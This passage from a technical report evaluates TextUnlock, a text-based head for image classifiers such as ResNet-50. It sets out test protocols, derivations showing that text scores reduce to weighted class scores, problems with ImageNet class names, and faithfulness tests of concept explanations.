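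Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that students gained less from training on only the teacher's top class than from training on all its probabilities. This supports TextUnlock's choice of target, though they measured success by accuracy.

### A test protocol

An operator who wants to replace W with a text-based head could test the new head with the protocol below. The protocol is original to this report, except for the control in step 6, which is adapted from one by Stanton and colleagues.

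1. Write down the pass marks before running anything.
2. Run both heads on held-out images, with identical cropping and resizing.
3. Record agreement, the three kinds of flips, KL divergence, total variation and the calibration error of each head.
4. Break the results down by class.
5. Repeat the comparison on shifted and corrupted images.
6. Compare the agreement with that of a control head.

The pass marks depend on what the classifier is used for. For the user who automatically accepts predictions above 80%, reasonable marks might be agreement of at least 98%, an average total variation distance of at most 0.02, and at most 1% of images crossing the 80% line in either direction. The last mark matters most to this user, and the standard measures don't include it. For a medical classifier, the operator might allow only a few flips from "malignant" to "benign", regardless of the total number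 of flips. Setting the marks before seeing the results prevents anyone from choosing marks that the new head is already known to meet.

Held-out images should not be used to train the mapper or to choose its settings. ImageNet's validation images are not used in training, but they probably influenced the choice of settings for TextUnlock, because Sammani and colleagues appear to have compared mapper sizes on them. The effect on agreement is likely to be small, and the operator can easily avoid it by choosing the settings on one half of the images and reporting results on the other.

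The number of images determines how precisely the test can measure agreement. If a is the observed agreement on N randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{a (1 - a)}{N}}$$

| Images | Flips at 98% agreement | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 |

With 50,000 images, an observed agreement of 98% means that the true value is probably between 97.88% and 98.12%. Showing that agreement exceeds a pass mark of 98% therefore requires an observed figure slightly above 98%. This calculation applies only to images like those in the test, so testing on ImageNet photographs, however many, does not establish the level of agreement on night-time security footage.

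Breaking agreement down by class can reveal failures that barely change the total. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if the new head never predicted one of the classes again, for instance because its name duplicates another's, overall agreement could fall by as little as 0.1 points. But 50 images are too few to measure a class's agreement precisely. One flip in 50 is compatible with a true agreement anywhere from about 89% to 99.9%. Some classes will also look bad by chance. If every class had a true agreement of 98%, about three of the 1,000 would still show 90% or less. The operator should retest the worst-looking classes on new images before drawing a conclusion.

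Shifted images, such as sketches or pictures from a new camera, differ in character from the training photographs. Corrupted images have added blur, noise or compression. The test should include both because the mapper learned to match W only on features that ordinary ImageNet photographs produce. On unusual features, W still computes the same weighted sums, but training did not determine what the nonlinear mapper does. Blur will lower the accuracy of both heads, so the test should measure how closely they agree at each level of blur. It should also include photographs that contain no listed class, like the earlier passport photograph. The original classifier spreads its probability across the classes in a characteristic way for such images, and a good copy should reproduce this.

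If agreement drops on these images, training the mapper on similar ones may not fix it. Stanton and colleagues found that students trained with added noise or unrelated images did worse on every measure than students trained with ordinary cropping and flipping. An operator who retrains the mapper should repeat the whole test.

The control is necessary because two accurate models agree on many images even if neither copied the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first can agree with the third on at most 60% of images, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%, simply because the second is more accurate. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of copying, they trained other students on an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

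A suitable control for a text-based head is a second mapper with the same design and the same frozen features, trained on the correct labels instead of o. If the control agrees with W on 95% of images and TextUnlock's head agrees with W on 95.3%, nearly all the agreement comes from the shared features and general accuracy. The comparison is most informative on the images the original classifier gets wrong (11,935 validation images for ResNet-50), because a faithful copy should repeat those mistakes.

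### When the original head still makes the predictions

If W stays in place and the text part only reads the features, the predictions cannot change. There is then no need to test accuracy, agreement, flips, KL divergence, total variation or calibration, to break the results down by class, or to test on shifted images.

The operator should still check that the installation changed nothing. Stanton and colleagues noticed that two networks with identical weights can make different predictions if they contain batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the values passing through them. ResNet-50 has such layers. If the software leaves them in training mode while the mapper trains, the averages drift and the classifier changes even though every weight is frozen (own inference). The operator can detect this by saving the logits for a few hundred images beforehand and comparing them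 with the logits for the same images afterwards. On the same hardware and software, the two sets should be identical or differ only by rounding.

An operator who keeps W for predictions and uses TextUnlock's head only for queries still has to measure how closely the two heads match, but can do so on every photograph. Both heads compute class probabilities from the same features, which takes very little compute. The program can then withhold the text scores whenever the top classes differ or the total variation distance exceeds a set limit, such as 0.1. This check needs no labels and catches failures on unusual images that a test in advance might miss. When a photograph passes, the two heads give it nearly the same class probabilities, although they may have computed them differently.

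Readers such as Text-to-Concept and TextCAVs produce no second set of class probabilities in normal use, so this check is not available for them.

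## What the answer to a new query is made of

A text-based head that passes these checks reproduces the classifier's answers for the 1,000 class names. The query "striped" is not a class name, and training gave the mapper no correct score for it. But its score follows from the class scores by simple algebra, which limits what we can learn from it about a photograph.

### A weighted sum of class scores

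In TextUnlock, the similarity between a photograph and class i is s_i = f̃ · u_i, where f̃ is the mapped features and u_i is the text vector of the class name. A query with text vector v gets the score f̃ · v. Suppose the class vectors span the text space, which means that adding and subtracting multiples of them can produce any vector of 384 numbers. Then there are weights a_i that produce v, and taking the dot product of both sides with f̃ gives the score (own derivation):

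$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i u_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tilde{f} \cdot v = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i \,(\tilde{f} \cdot u_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i s_i$$

The weights depend only on the text encoder, and the photograph affects the score only through the class similarities s_i. The score for "striped" therefore combines the scores for tiger, zebra, goldfish and the other classes using the same weights for every photograph.

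An invented case with three classes and two dimensions makes this concrete. The photograph's mapped features are (0.96, 0.28).

| Text | Vector | Similarity with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 0) | 0.96 |
| Zebra | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| Goldfish | (0, −1) | −0.28 |
| Striped | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.936 |

The "striped" vector is 0.35 times the tiger vector plus 0.75 times the zebra vector. Combining the similarities with the same weights gives 0.35 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.936, which matches the score in the table.

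This score has a well-defined total but no unique split among the classes. One mixture attributes 0.60 of it to zebra, but "striped" is also 0.8 times tiger minus 0.6 times goldfish, which gives the same 0.936 without using zebra. Three vectors in two dimensions always allow more than one mixture, and so do 1,000 vectors in 384 dimensions.

The identity also holds for Text-to-Concept if the text vectors of the 1,000 class names span CLIP's 512 dimensions. But Text-to-Concept fits its map to CLIP's image vectors, so the class similarities in the sum need not match the classifier's probabilities, whereas TextUnlock trains them to match.

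### Better copying leaves less room

If the new head copies the original distribution o exactly, each similarity multiplied by the temperature scale t equals the logarithm of the class's original probability, plus a constant c that is the same for all classes. Substituting this into the weighted sum gives (own derivation)

$$\tilde{f} \cdot v = \frac{1}{t}\Big(\sum_i a_i \log o_i + c \sum_i a_i\Big)$$

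With a scale of 10, the toy photograph has probabilities of 83.2% for tiger, 16.8% for zebra and 0.0003% for goldfish, and c is 9.78. The formula again returns 0.936.

With an exact copy, the photograph can affect the score only through its class probabilities. If the classifier gives identical probabilities to a tiger in snow and a tiger in grass, the query "snow" gets the same score for both, even if the features f encode the snow. The mapper could record the snow in f̃ only by changing some of the class similarities, which would make the copy less accurate. The lower the mapper's loss, the less information about the photograph a text score can contain beyond o. The rest of the answer comes from where the text encoder places words.

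This limit is less severe because o contains 1,000 probabilities, not just a top class. Snow might change the score by lowering the probability of zebra from 0.01% to 0.001%. But training only weakly constrains such small probabilities. If the mapper missed this change, the loss would be only about 0.00007 higher than for an exact copy, but the zebra similarity would be wrong by 0.077 at a scale of 30 (own arithmetic). Most of that error would carry over to the score of any query that depends heavily on zebra, even though every measure of copying would look excellent.

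The argument depends on three conditions:

- **Rank.** The class vectors must span all 384 dimensions. A list of 1,000 names makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. An engineer can check by computing the singular values of U, which takes no images. Very small singular values are a warning, because queries in those directions need large weights of opposite sign. With a weight of 20, a copying error of 0.01 in one class similarity changes the score by 0.2.
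- **Temperature scale.** The weighted sum of similarities holds with or without a scale. The formula with log o needs one, since without it the new head cannot match confident probabilities.
- **Additive constant.** Softmax removes c, so the probabilities do not show it directly. In the toy case, the zebra vector is 0.6 times tiger minus 0.8 times goldfish, and only one value of c is consistent with this relation. ImageNet's names would have 616 such relations, which normally determine c too. If they don't, the fixed length of f̃ still leaves at most two possible values. In practice the prompts share most of their wording, so c may be poorly determined and could move the scores of all queries up or down together.

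### When the class list is short

With fewer classes than dimensions, part of most queries lies outside the span of the class names. The score then has a second term:

$$\tilde{f} \cdot v = \sum_i a_i s_i + \tilde{f} \cdot v_{\perp}$$

Here v⊥ is the part of the query that no mixture of class names can produce. The class similarities don't depend on the direction of f̃ outside the span, so the loss gives the mapper no information about it.

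In a three-dimensional example, the class tiger is at (1, 0, 0), the class zebra is at (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the query "muddy" is at (0.6, 0, 0.8). One mapper sends a photograph to (0.8, 0, 0.6) and another sends it to (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both give similarities of 0.80 for tiger and 0.48 for zebra, so they are equally good copies. But "muddy" scores 0.96 with the first mapper and 0 with the second.

The probabilities depend only on differences between class similarities, so with K classes the loss can control at most K − 1 directions. The table compares K − 1 with MiniLM's 384 dimensions (own arithmetic). The last column gives the average share of a random query's squared length that lies in those directions.

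| Image collection | Classes | Directions the loss can control | Share of a random query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 1 | 0.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 9 | 2.3% |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 46 | 12% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 364 | 95% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 384 | 100% |

A real query such as "woven" is probably closer to DTD's texture names than a random vector would be, so more of it lies in trained directions. Even so, a near-perfect copy of a ten-class classifier can still give arbitrary answers to most queries.

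An operator can detect this by training the mapper twice from different random starting weights. The trained part of each score should stay about the same, while the untrained part can change. The operator can also remove v⊥ from the query before scoring and report how much of the query is left. If only 5% of "muddy" remains, this classifier's class list cannot express the question.

### ConSE: the same idea without training

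Researchers had used class probabilities to place images among words long before TextUnlock. Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, described a method called ConSE that needs no mapper. It takes the classifier's most likely classes and averages their word vectors, weighted by their probabilities. With all classes included, the image's vector is

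$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} o_i u_i$$

If a classifier gives a photograph 60% for lion and 40% for tiger, g is 0.6 times the lion vector plus 0.4 times the tiger vector. Norouzi and colleagues point out that g is probably close to the vector for "liger", a cross between the two, although the classifier has no liger class.

ConSE was tested with a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and word vectors learned from Wikipedia. The test photographs came from other ImageNet categories, grouped by their distance from the training classes in WordNet's hierarchy. The table shows how often the correct label ranked first.

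| New labels | Number | Using the top class only | Using the top ten classes | Top ten, with the 1,000 training labels also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within two steps | 1,589 | 9.3% | 9.4% | 0.3% |
| Within three steps | 7,860 | 2.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| All | 20,841 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Guessing among 1,589 labels would give 0.06%, so the first result is about 150 times better than chance. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the top class. With only that class, ConSE looks up which new labels have names similar to the predicted one, so every photograph with the same prediction gets the same list. A method can therefore do far better than chance on new labels while adding almost no information about the individual photograph beyond its predicted class.

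Norouzi and colleagues compared ConSE with DeViSE, which replaces the classifier's last layer with one trained to map images to the word vectors of their correct labels. DeViSE did worse, reaching 6.0% on the nearest group of labels. They suspect that its map fitted the training labels too closely.

TextUnlock's printed loss, which has no temperature scale, leads to almost the same vector as ConSE. By the earlier approximation of this loss, training turns f̃ towards g − ū, which is ConSE's vector minus the plain average of the class vectors, ū. The approximation leaves out about half the variance of the similarities, which is only 0.005 if their standard deviation is 0.1. The score for a query becomes

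$$\tilde{f} \cdot v \approx \frac{\sum_i o_i \,(u_i \cdot v) - \bar{u} \cdot v}{\|g - \bar{u}\|}$$

Each u_i · v is the similarity between a class name and the query. Anyone with the classifier's probabilities and the text encoder could calculate this formula directly, without a mapper. If the classifier is 99.9% sure of "tiger", g is within 0.002 of the tiger vector whatever the photograph shows, so a white tiger and an orange one would get nearly the same score for "orange".

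If training uses a temperature scale, the similarities follow the logarithms of the probabilities, so differences among unlikely classes can have more influence. Whether TextUnlock's implementation includes a scale therefore affects both the answers to queries and the accuracy of the probabilities.

ConSE also keeps some information that TextUnlock discards by scaling every vector to length 1. Norouzi and colleagues note that the length of g indicates confidence, since averaging the vectors of unrelated names produces a shorter vector. For the 60% lion and 40% tiger photograph, the length would be 0.93 if the two names' vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.7, but 0.72 if they were at right angles (own arithmetic).

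### Singers, hammers and kitchens

The identity explains some strange results Sammani and colleagues reported in the first version of their preprint. They ranked the 20,000 most common English words for individual photographs. For a bird the classifier recognised as a drake, the top words included "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric". For an African grey, a parrot, they included "Ethiopian" and "Tanzania" as well as "grey" and "african".

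The classifier is very unlikely to have detected singers or countries in photographs of birds. When it is confident of "drake", the mapped features move close to that word's text vector, which the text encoder has placed near musicians. Sammani and colleagues note that sensible words such as "duck" also ranked high for the drake. But "duck", like "Rihanna", could rank high because the encoder associates it with the class name, so its high rank is not evidence of what the classifier used, even though the word is correct.

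The same doubt applies to a more convincing example. Sammani and colleagues compared the top concepts for the hammerhead shark and the tiger shark. "Harpoon" and "lobster hammer" appeared only for the hammerhead, and they conclude that these concepts describe the shape of the head and drive the prediction. But a text encoder would probably put "lobster hammer" near "hammerhead shark" because both contain "hammer". The concept could therefore rank high even if the classifier recognised the shark only by its skin or the colour of the water (own inference).

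However, class probabilities carry information about things outside the class list. In the same version of the preprint, Sammani and colleagues used 15 converted ImageNet classifiers to sort Places365 photographs into 365 scene categories, with no further training. They encoded a prompt of the form "a scene of a {class} location" for each category and chose the prompt most similar to the photograph.

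| Classifier | Correct scene first | Correct scene in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled control | 0.24% | 1.54% |
| DenseNet-161 (lowest) | 10.55% | 25.18% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.58% | 25.14% |
| ConvNeXt with extra pretraining (highest) | 14.36% | 31.64% |

The control, which shuffled the classifier's weights across the classes, did about as well as guessing. The real classifiers did about 40 to 60 times better, but far worse than models trained on scene labels. A photograph of a kitchen shows how a classifier can match a scene it has no class for. ImageNet has classes for stoves, refrigerators, microwaves and dishwashers, and the classifier will probably give several of them some probability. Their names are close to "kitchen" in text space, so the weighted sum for "kitchen" is high.

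This is real information about the photograph, and it comes from the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier has any internal representation of kitchens. The link from appliances to kitchens could come entirely from the text encoder. The shuffled control cannot test this because shuffling destroys the match between photographs and class names. ConSE would be a more useful control, since it uses the same probabilities and the same encoder without a mapper. Some scenes, such as barns and greenhouses, are also ImageNet classes, so results for each scene category would help separate transfer from simple name matching.

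### Swapping the names

Suppose an engineer accidentally swaps the names "zebra" and "goldfish" in the prompts. The classifier is unaffected, because it outputs a list of numbered scores and the names appear only in the prompts. But the mapper learns to send zebra photographs to the text vector for "goldfish", so "fins" and "orange" get high scores for a zebra photograph and "striped" gets a low one (own thought experiment).

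The head could still reproduce the original classifier's 1,000 class probabilities almost perfectly, and so score very well on agreement, KL divergence and total variation distance, while giving false answers about new words. None of these measures can therefore show whether those answers are correct.

Swapping all 1,000 names at random would probably make the copy somewhat worse. A classifier tends to confuse related classes, such as two breeds of terrier, and the names of related classes usually have similar text vectors. After a random swap, classes with similar probabilities would have names scattered across text space, which is harder for the mapper to fit. An engineer could train one mapper with the correct names and another with shuffled names, then compare their losses on held-out images. The gap would indicate how well the encoder's arrangement of the names suits the classifier,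 but it would not validate the answer to any single query.

Some of ImageNet's class names are partly wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, examined the class "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. Its photographs also include South American wild cats and actual tigers. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, classified 57.2% of the class's training photographs as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Kisel and colleagues trust the 23.8% as an estimate of the share of real tigers. A classifier trained on this class has learned to recognise a mixture of animals, but TextUnlock represents the mixture with the text vector for a single name.

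A class's name can also misdescribe its photographs. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for focusing the sun's rays to start a fire, but Kisel and colleagues found that the class shows ordinary sunglasses, which also have another class. They also found that all the validation photographs in "canoe" show kayaks. An operator should therefore look at some photographs from each class before trusting its name.

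### Wording a query

An ambiguous name needs a short addition that selects the right meaning. This matters most for class names, because a wrong meaning there affects every query that depends on the class. According to *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019), half of ImageNet's word labels are shared with at least one other WordNet concept. *NamedMask* (2022) distinguishes two pairs of classes with identical names by calling them "crane bird" and "tower crane", and "cardigan sweater" and "cardigan welsh corgi".

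*Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (Ogezi, Hauer and Kondrak, 2023) measured how much clearer wording helps CLIP. When the two crane classes, the machine and the bird, had the same label, CLIP recognised 0% of the machines and 46% of the birds. With descriptions that a language model wrote from each class's WordNet entry, it recognised 76% of the machines and 78% of the birds.

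Dictionary definitions, or glosses, should supplement the class name, not replace it. Ogezi and colleagues found that CLIP's overall ImageNet accuracy was 71.0% with a simple prompt containing the class name, but only 44.7% with WordNet's glosses alone. These glosses often contain little about appearance. The one for "brambling", for example, is "Eurasian finch". *Large-Scale Zero-Shot Image Classification from Rich and Diverse Textual Descriptions* (2021) notes that every ImageNet class has a WordNet gloss, so there is always one to add. But the gloss must fit the photographs. Adding WordNet's definition to "sunglass", for example, would make the name less accurate.

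Adding the name of the parent category is often enough to clarify an ambiguous class name. When *Fake it till you make it* (2022) used bare class names to generate pictures, "papillon" produced butterflies instead of the dog breed. The paper reduces this ambiguity by adding the parent category or the definition to the prompt. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) also adds parent names, but warns that very abstract ones such as "artifact" make CLIP's predictions less robust. A more specific name can help too. Most ImageNet photographs labelled "balloon" show hot-air balloons, so "hot-air balloon" would describe them better.

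This evidence all comes from CLIP and image generators. The advice probably applies to a text-only encoder such as MiniLM too, since the ambiguity is in the words, but it should be tested on a converted classifier. Additions to class names should be as short as possible, because a long description in the training prompts affects later answers. A query can be more detailed, since it doesn't change the mapper.

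A query's score is more informative when compared with the scores of realistic alternatives. For "striped", these might be "spotted" and "plain", with all three written in the same sentence pattern. The comparison removes much of what the prompts share, and it removes the constant c completely if each query's weights add up to the same total. Averaging several phrasings of each query may also help. Radford and colleagues found that combining better prompts with averaging raised CLIP's accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets, compared with using class names alone.

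Class names are a poor comparison set for a new query word. When the classifier is confident of "tiger", the mapped features lie close to the tiger vector, so no other text can match them as well as "tiger" does. This is probably why ConSE's accuracy fell from 9.4% to 0.3% once the training labels were allowed as answers. A photograph may therefore show stripes even when "striped" ranks low among the class names.

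A text score is better interpreted by comparing it with the same query's scores on a few thousand other photographs than by reading it as a probability. If a photograph scores 0.3 for "striped" and only 2% of the others score higher, "striped" fits it unusually well by the standards of this mapper and this encoder. The 0.3 does not mean that the photograph has a 30% chance of showing stripes, or that stripes account for 30% of the prediction. Applying softmax to a few queries produces numbers that look like probabilities, but they change with the temperature scale and with every query added to the list.

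## Testing whether the answers reflect the classifier's own computation

A text score describes the classifier only if it depends on the same things as the classifier's decision. Freezing the image network guarantees part of this, because the class head W and the mapper start from the same features. But it doesn't guarantee that a new head maps those features to classes the way W does, and TextUnlock's nonlinear mapper can respond to parts of the features that W ignores.

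### Directions that the class head ignores

More than half of the dimensions in ResNet-50's feature space have no effect on its class logits (own derivation). Adding a vector d to the features changes the tiger logit by d · w, where w is the tiger column of the class head's weight matrix W. For all 1,000 logits to stay the same, d has to satisfy 1,000 equations of the form d · w = 0, one per class. Since d has 2,048 entries, the features can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting the prediction.

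In a small example, a classifier has three features, for stripes, orange fur and snow. The columns of W are (2, 2, 0) for tiger and (2, −1, 0) for zebra. A photograph with features (1, 1, 0) gets logits of 4 for tiger and 1 for zebra. A snowy photograph with features (1, 1, 5) gets the same logits, because snow has zero weight for both classes. In a real network, the directions that don't affect the logits are usually mixtures of many features, so looking for zeros in W won't find them.

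TextUnlock's training does not force the mapper to ignore these directions too. If most training photographs of huskies show snow, the mapper can use snow as evidence for "husky" even though W uses only the dog's face. The two heads may then give different predictions for a husky on a beach.

An engineer can test for this directly (own proposal). The part of the features that W uses is

$$f_{\text{used}} = W (W^{\top} W)^{-1} W^{\top} f$$

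and the rest, f − f_used, has no effect on any logit. The engineer takes the used part from one photograph, adds the ignored part from another, and passes the sum through both heads. The original logits cannot change, so any change in a text score comes from something W ignores. The text interface passes if these changes are small compared with the usual differences between photographs. Some of the combined vectors may be unlike anything a real photograph produces, so a failure is more convincing if it also occurs when the two photographs are similar.

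The same test needs no photographs for Text-to-Concept. Apart from the division by vector lengths, its score uses a fixed column of weights for each query, so the engineer can calculate how much of that column lies in the ignored directions. A random column would have about 51% of its squared length there (1,048/2,048).

Some classifiers have no feature direction that leaves every logit unchanged. ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so the 1,000 equations may have no solution except d = 0. But each logit depends on only one direction in feature space, and a text score can easily depend on other directions.

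### Present in the features or used in the decision

A concept can be clearly present in the features and have no effect on the predicted class. Suppose a vector v of length 1 represents a concept such as "striped" in feature space. Removing the concept means moving the features along v until their component in that direction equals its average over many photographs, μ. The tiger logit then falls by (own derivation)

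$$\text{drop} = (f \cdot v - \mu) \times (v \cdot w)$$

The first factor measures how strongly the concept is present in the photograph, and the second measures how much the tiger class uses the concept. The table gives an invented example.

| Concept | Presence above average | Use by the tiger class | Drop in tiger logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Tall grass | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

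A method that ranks concepts by presence puts snow first, even though removing the snow doesn't change the classifier's output. Text-to-Concept's score is closest to a measure of presence, while TextCAVs measures the classifier's sensitivity to a concept. Explaining a single prediction requires multiplying presence by sensitivity, much as TEXTER ranks its units by value times weight.

The effect on the tiger logit can still be misleading, because probabilities depend on the gaps between logits. If the zebra class also uses stripes with a weight of 0.9, removing them lowers both logits by 1.8 and doesn't change the choice between tiger and zebra. Stripes explain why the classifier chose tiger over goldfish, but not why it chose tiger over zebra. An explanation should therefore specify the alternative class, which is usually the runner-up.

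### What the published checks of TextUnlock measure

In earlier checks, Sammani and colleagues found that accuracy fell below 2% when they replaced the image's features or randomised the mapper's weights, so the text-based head depends on the image. But those checks covered only the 1,000 class names, and a mapper trained with swapped names would also pass them.

Sammani and colleagues also compared the highest-scoring concepts from each converted classifier with those from CLIP for each image. They measured agreement using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if one model's concepts provide no information about the other's and 1 if they agree perfectly. It was 0.681 for DINOv2, 0.704 for EfficientNetV2-M and 0.711 for the newer ViT-B/16 weights. They conclude that the method detects the key concepts.

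This measure tests agreement with CLIP, not faithfulness to the classifier. If a classifier recognises huskies by snow and CLIP recognises them by their faces, a faithful reader should disagree with CLIP. Sammani and colleagues criticise Text-to-Concept for interpreting CLIP instead of the classifier, so it is odd for them to cite a high score on this measure in favour of their own method. They also give no figure for a control, such as an untrained mapper. In its standard form, mutual information increases with any consistent relationship between two sets of labels, so a reader that always reported "sand" where CLIP reported "snow" would score no lower.

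A third check removes concepts from the concept bottleneck model that Sammani and colleagues build from the text-based head. They chose ten ImageNet classes and had a language model suggest five concepts for each, such as "fins" for the tench. Setting the scores of the five concepts for an image's class to zero lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 version from 96.8% to 76.0%. The bottleneck model therefore relies on these concepts, but its predictions do not use W, so the drop does not establish that the original classifier uses fins to recognise a tench.

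### Comparing what the two heads respond to

A more direct test compares attribution maps, heatmaps of how much each part of the image contributed to a score. For ResNet-50's original head, the map is exact (own derivation). The features are averaged over 49 positions, so the tiger logit, apart from the constant, is the average of 49 contributions. Each contribution is the dot product of that position's features and the tiger column w. The text-based head has no fixed column, but the gradient g of its tiger similarity at a given photograph can replace w. The engineer computes both maps for several thousand photographs and correlates them.

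Matching maps are necessary but not sufficient, because two heads can use different features from the same position, such as the colour and the texture of the same fur. The engineer should therefore also compare the columns. The original head's choice between tiger and zebra depends on the tiger column minus the zebra column, and the text-based head's choice depends on the corresponding difference between gradients. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.3 would be far from chance, but a close copy should be much nearer to 1.

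The control from the earlier test protocol, a mapper trained on the correct labels, would also work here. TextUnlock passes if its maps and gradients are clearly closer to W's than the control's are. Sammani and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Moving the features and watching the original logits

We can test whether W uses a concept by removing or adding the concept and checking how the original logits change. Several research groups published tests of this kind in 2026. FaithTrace, by Yamauchi and colleagues, finds the direction in feature space that most increases the similarity between the mapped features and a phrase. It then calculates how fast the logit of the predicted class rises along this direction. A negative value means making the photograph more like the phrase makes the predicted class less likely, so the phrase is a poor explanation.

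They applied this test to the top phrase from each of several methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. All methods chose from the same 130 phrases per prediction, as TEXTER does. The table gives the share of top phrases that lower the logit.

| How the phrase was chosen | ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 85.5% | 78.7% |
| Text-to-Concept | 39.0% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 25.4% | 62.5% |
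| FaithTrace | 3.6% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace chooses the phrase with the highest value on this same test, so its figures are not independent evidence. They do show that for 3.6% of the photographs, all 130 phrases lowered ResNet-50's logit. The figures for the other methods are more informative. More than a third of the phrases that Text-to-Concept ranks first for ResNet-50 lower the logit of the class they are supposed to explain. TEXTER does better with ResNet-50 but worse with the self-supervised transformer, so a method that passes on one classifier needs to be tested again on each new classifier.

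Random phrases lower the logit surprisingly often, given that language models wrote all of them to suit the class. One possible reason is that moving towards any phrase also moves away from the photograph's current position, which already suits the predicted class (own inference). If so, zero is too strict a dividing line, and comparing phrases with each other is safer than counting negative values.

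Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the features by larger amounts, from 1% to 32% of their length, and measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up. With FaithTrace's top three phrases for ResNet-50, moving towards the phrase raised confidence by a total of 0.032 over six step sizes, or about half a percentage point per step, and moving away lowered it by 0.048. The totals for Text-to-Concept were 0.0002 and 0.010. FaithTrace's phrases have more influence, but a typical phrase still accounts for little of a prediction. The effects were larger on 100 misclassified photographs, at 0.138 and 0.173, probably because those predictions were already less certain.

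In one photograph, the classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Text-to-Concept's explanation was "bird in motion", while FaithTrace's was "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so FaithTrace's explanation is plausible. A decisive test would replace the background and check whether the prediction changes.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, test groups of concepts together. Their method rebuilds the classifier's features from named parts:

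1. A language model suggests 25 concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A filter removes any that overlap with the class name.
2. CLIP scores each concept at each position in the image. A small red circle marks the position while CLIP processes the image.
3. With these scores fixed, the program finds one vector per concept so that the scores multiplied by the vectors add up to the classifier's features as closely as possible.
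4. For a new photograph, it keeps the vectors fixed and calculates how much of each one the features contain.

The unchanged class head then classifies the rebuilt features. The insertion test adds the most important concepts first and measures how quickly the original prediction returns. The deletion test removes them first and measures how quickly the prediction is lost. Higher values are better in both tests. The results below are for a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. The other three methods find concepts that have no names.

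| Method | Agreement with the original predictions | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | 100.0% | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |

ICE reproduces nearly every prediction but does by far the worst on deletion, while CRAFT reproduces fewer and does much better. Rebuilt features can therefore preserve predictions that don't depend on the concepts identified as important. Akash and colleagues found the same within their own method when they let the program learn the scores instead of fixing them with CLIP. Accuracy stayed the same, but the deletion result fell sharply.

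Insertion and deletion test whether the vectors matter to the classifier, but not whether they have the right names. If someone swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after step 3, every number in the table would stay the same, because the vectors would not change (own argument). *ConEx* (2026), a method for concept-based heatmaps, sensibly reports insertion and deletion together with separate measures for validating the concept vectors. A simple check for a text interface is to remove the "striped" direction and confirm that an independent stripe detector, trained on labelled photographs, responds to the change while a detector for orange fur does not.

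A removal test should compare each phrase with random directions of the same length. For example, it might require that removing a top phrase lowers the original logit more than removing a random direction does in 95% of trials. The engineer should also report how much of the logit the named concepts leave unexplained. *FaCT* (2025) describes networks in which the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit, but the method requires building a new network, so it can't explain an existing one.

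### A planted shortcut and its clean twin

Nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary classifier in advance. An engineer can get around this by training one classifier to rely on a known shortcut and a second one not to. The closest published example for a text interface is the chest X-ray experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, in which sentences about support devices became much more common for the network trained on biased data.

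*TextCAM* (2025) includes a similar test with computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and balls. One model classifies shape and another classifies colour. For a picture of a red ball, the right explanation is "ball" for the first model and "red" for the second. A reader that ignored the model and only described the picture would give the same word for both, so it could be right for at most one (own argument). But this test would be too easy for TextUnlock, which would have been trained on "ball" and "red" as class names.

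A suitable test for TextUnlock needs two classifiers with the same class names. It might work like this (own proposal):

1. Add a green border to the training photographs of churches for the first classifier. For the second, add the border to the same number of photographs chosen at random from all classes.
2. Confirm that the shortcut works. Adding the border to photographs of dogs should often change the first classifier's prediction to "church", but not the second's.
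3. Fit the text interface to each classifier with the same images, text encoder and settings.
4. Query both with "green border" on the same photographs, and with control phrases such as "red border" and "stone tower".

The interface passes if "green border" scores clearly higher for the first classifier than for its twin, but the control phrases do not. Repeating the procedure with several pairs of classifiers would show how much the scores vary by chance.

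TextUnlock would probably fail this test even if its mapper copied both classifiers perfectly. Given a photograph of a church with a border, both classifiers might assign "church" a probability above 99%. TextUnlock's text score depends on the photograph almost entirely through the class scores, so "green border" would get nearly the same score for both classifiers. A method that uses the church column of W, such as TextCAVs or FaithTrace, is more likely to pass, because the two classifiers' columns should differ in how they weight the border.

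### An untrained network

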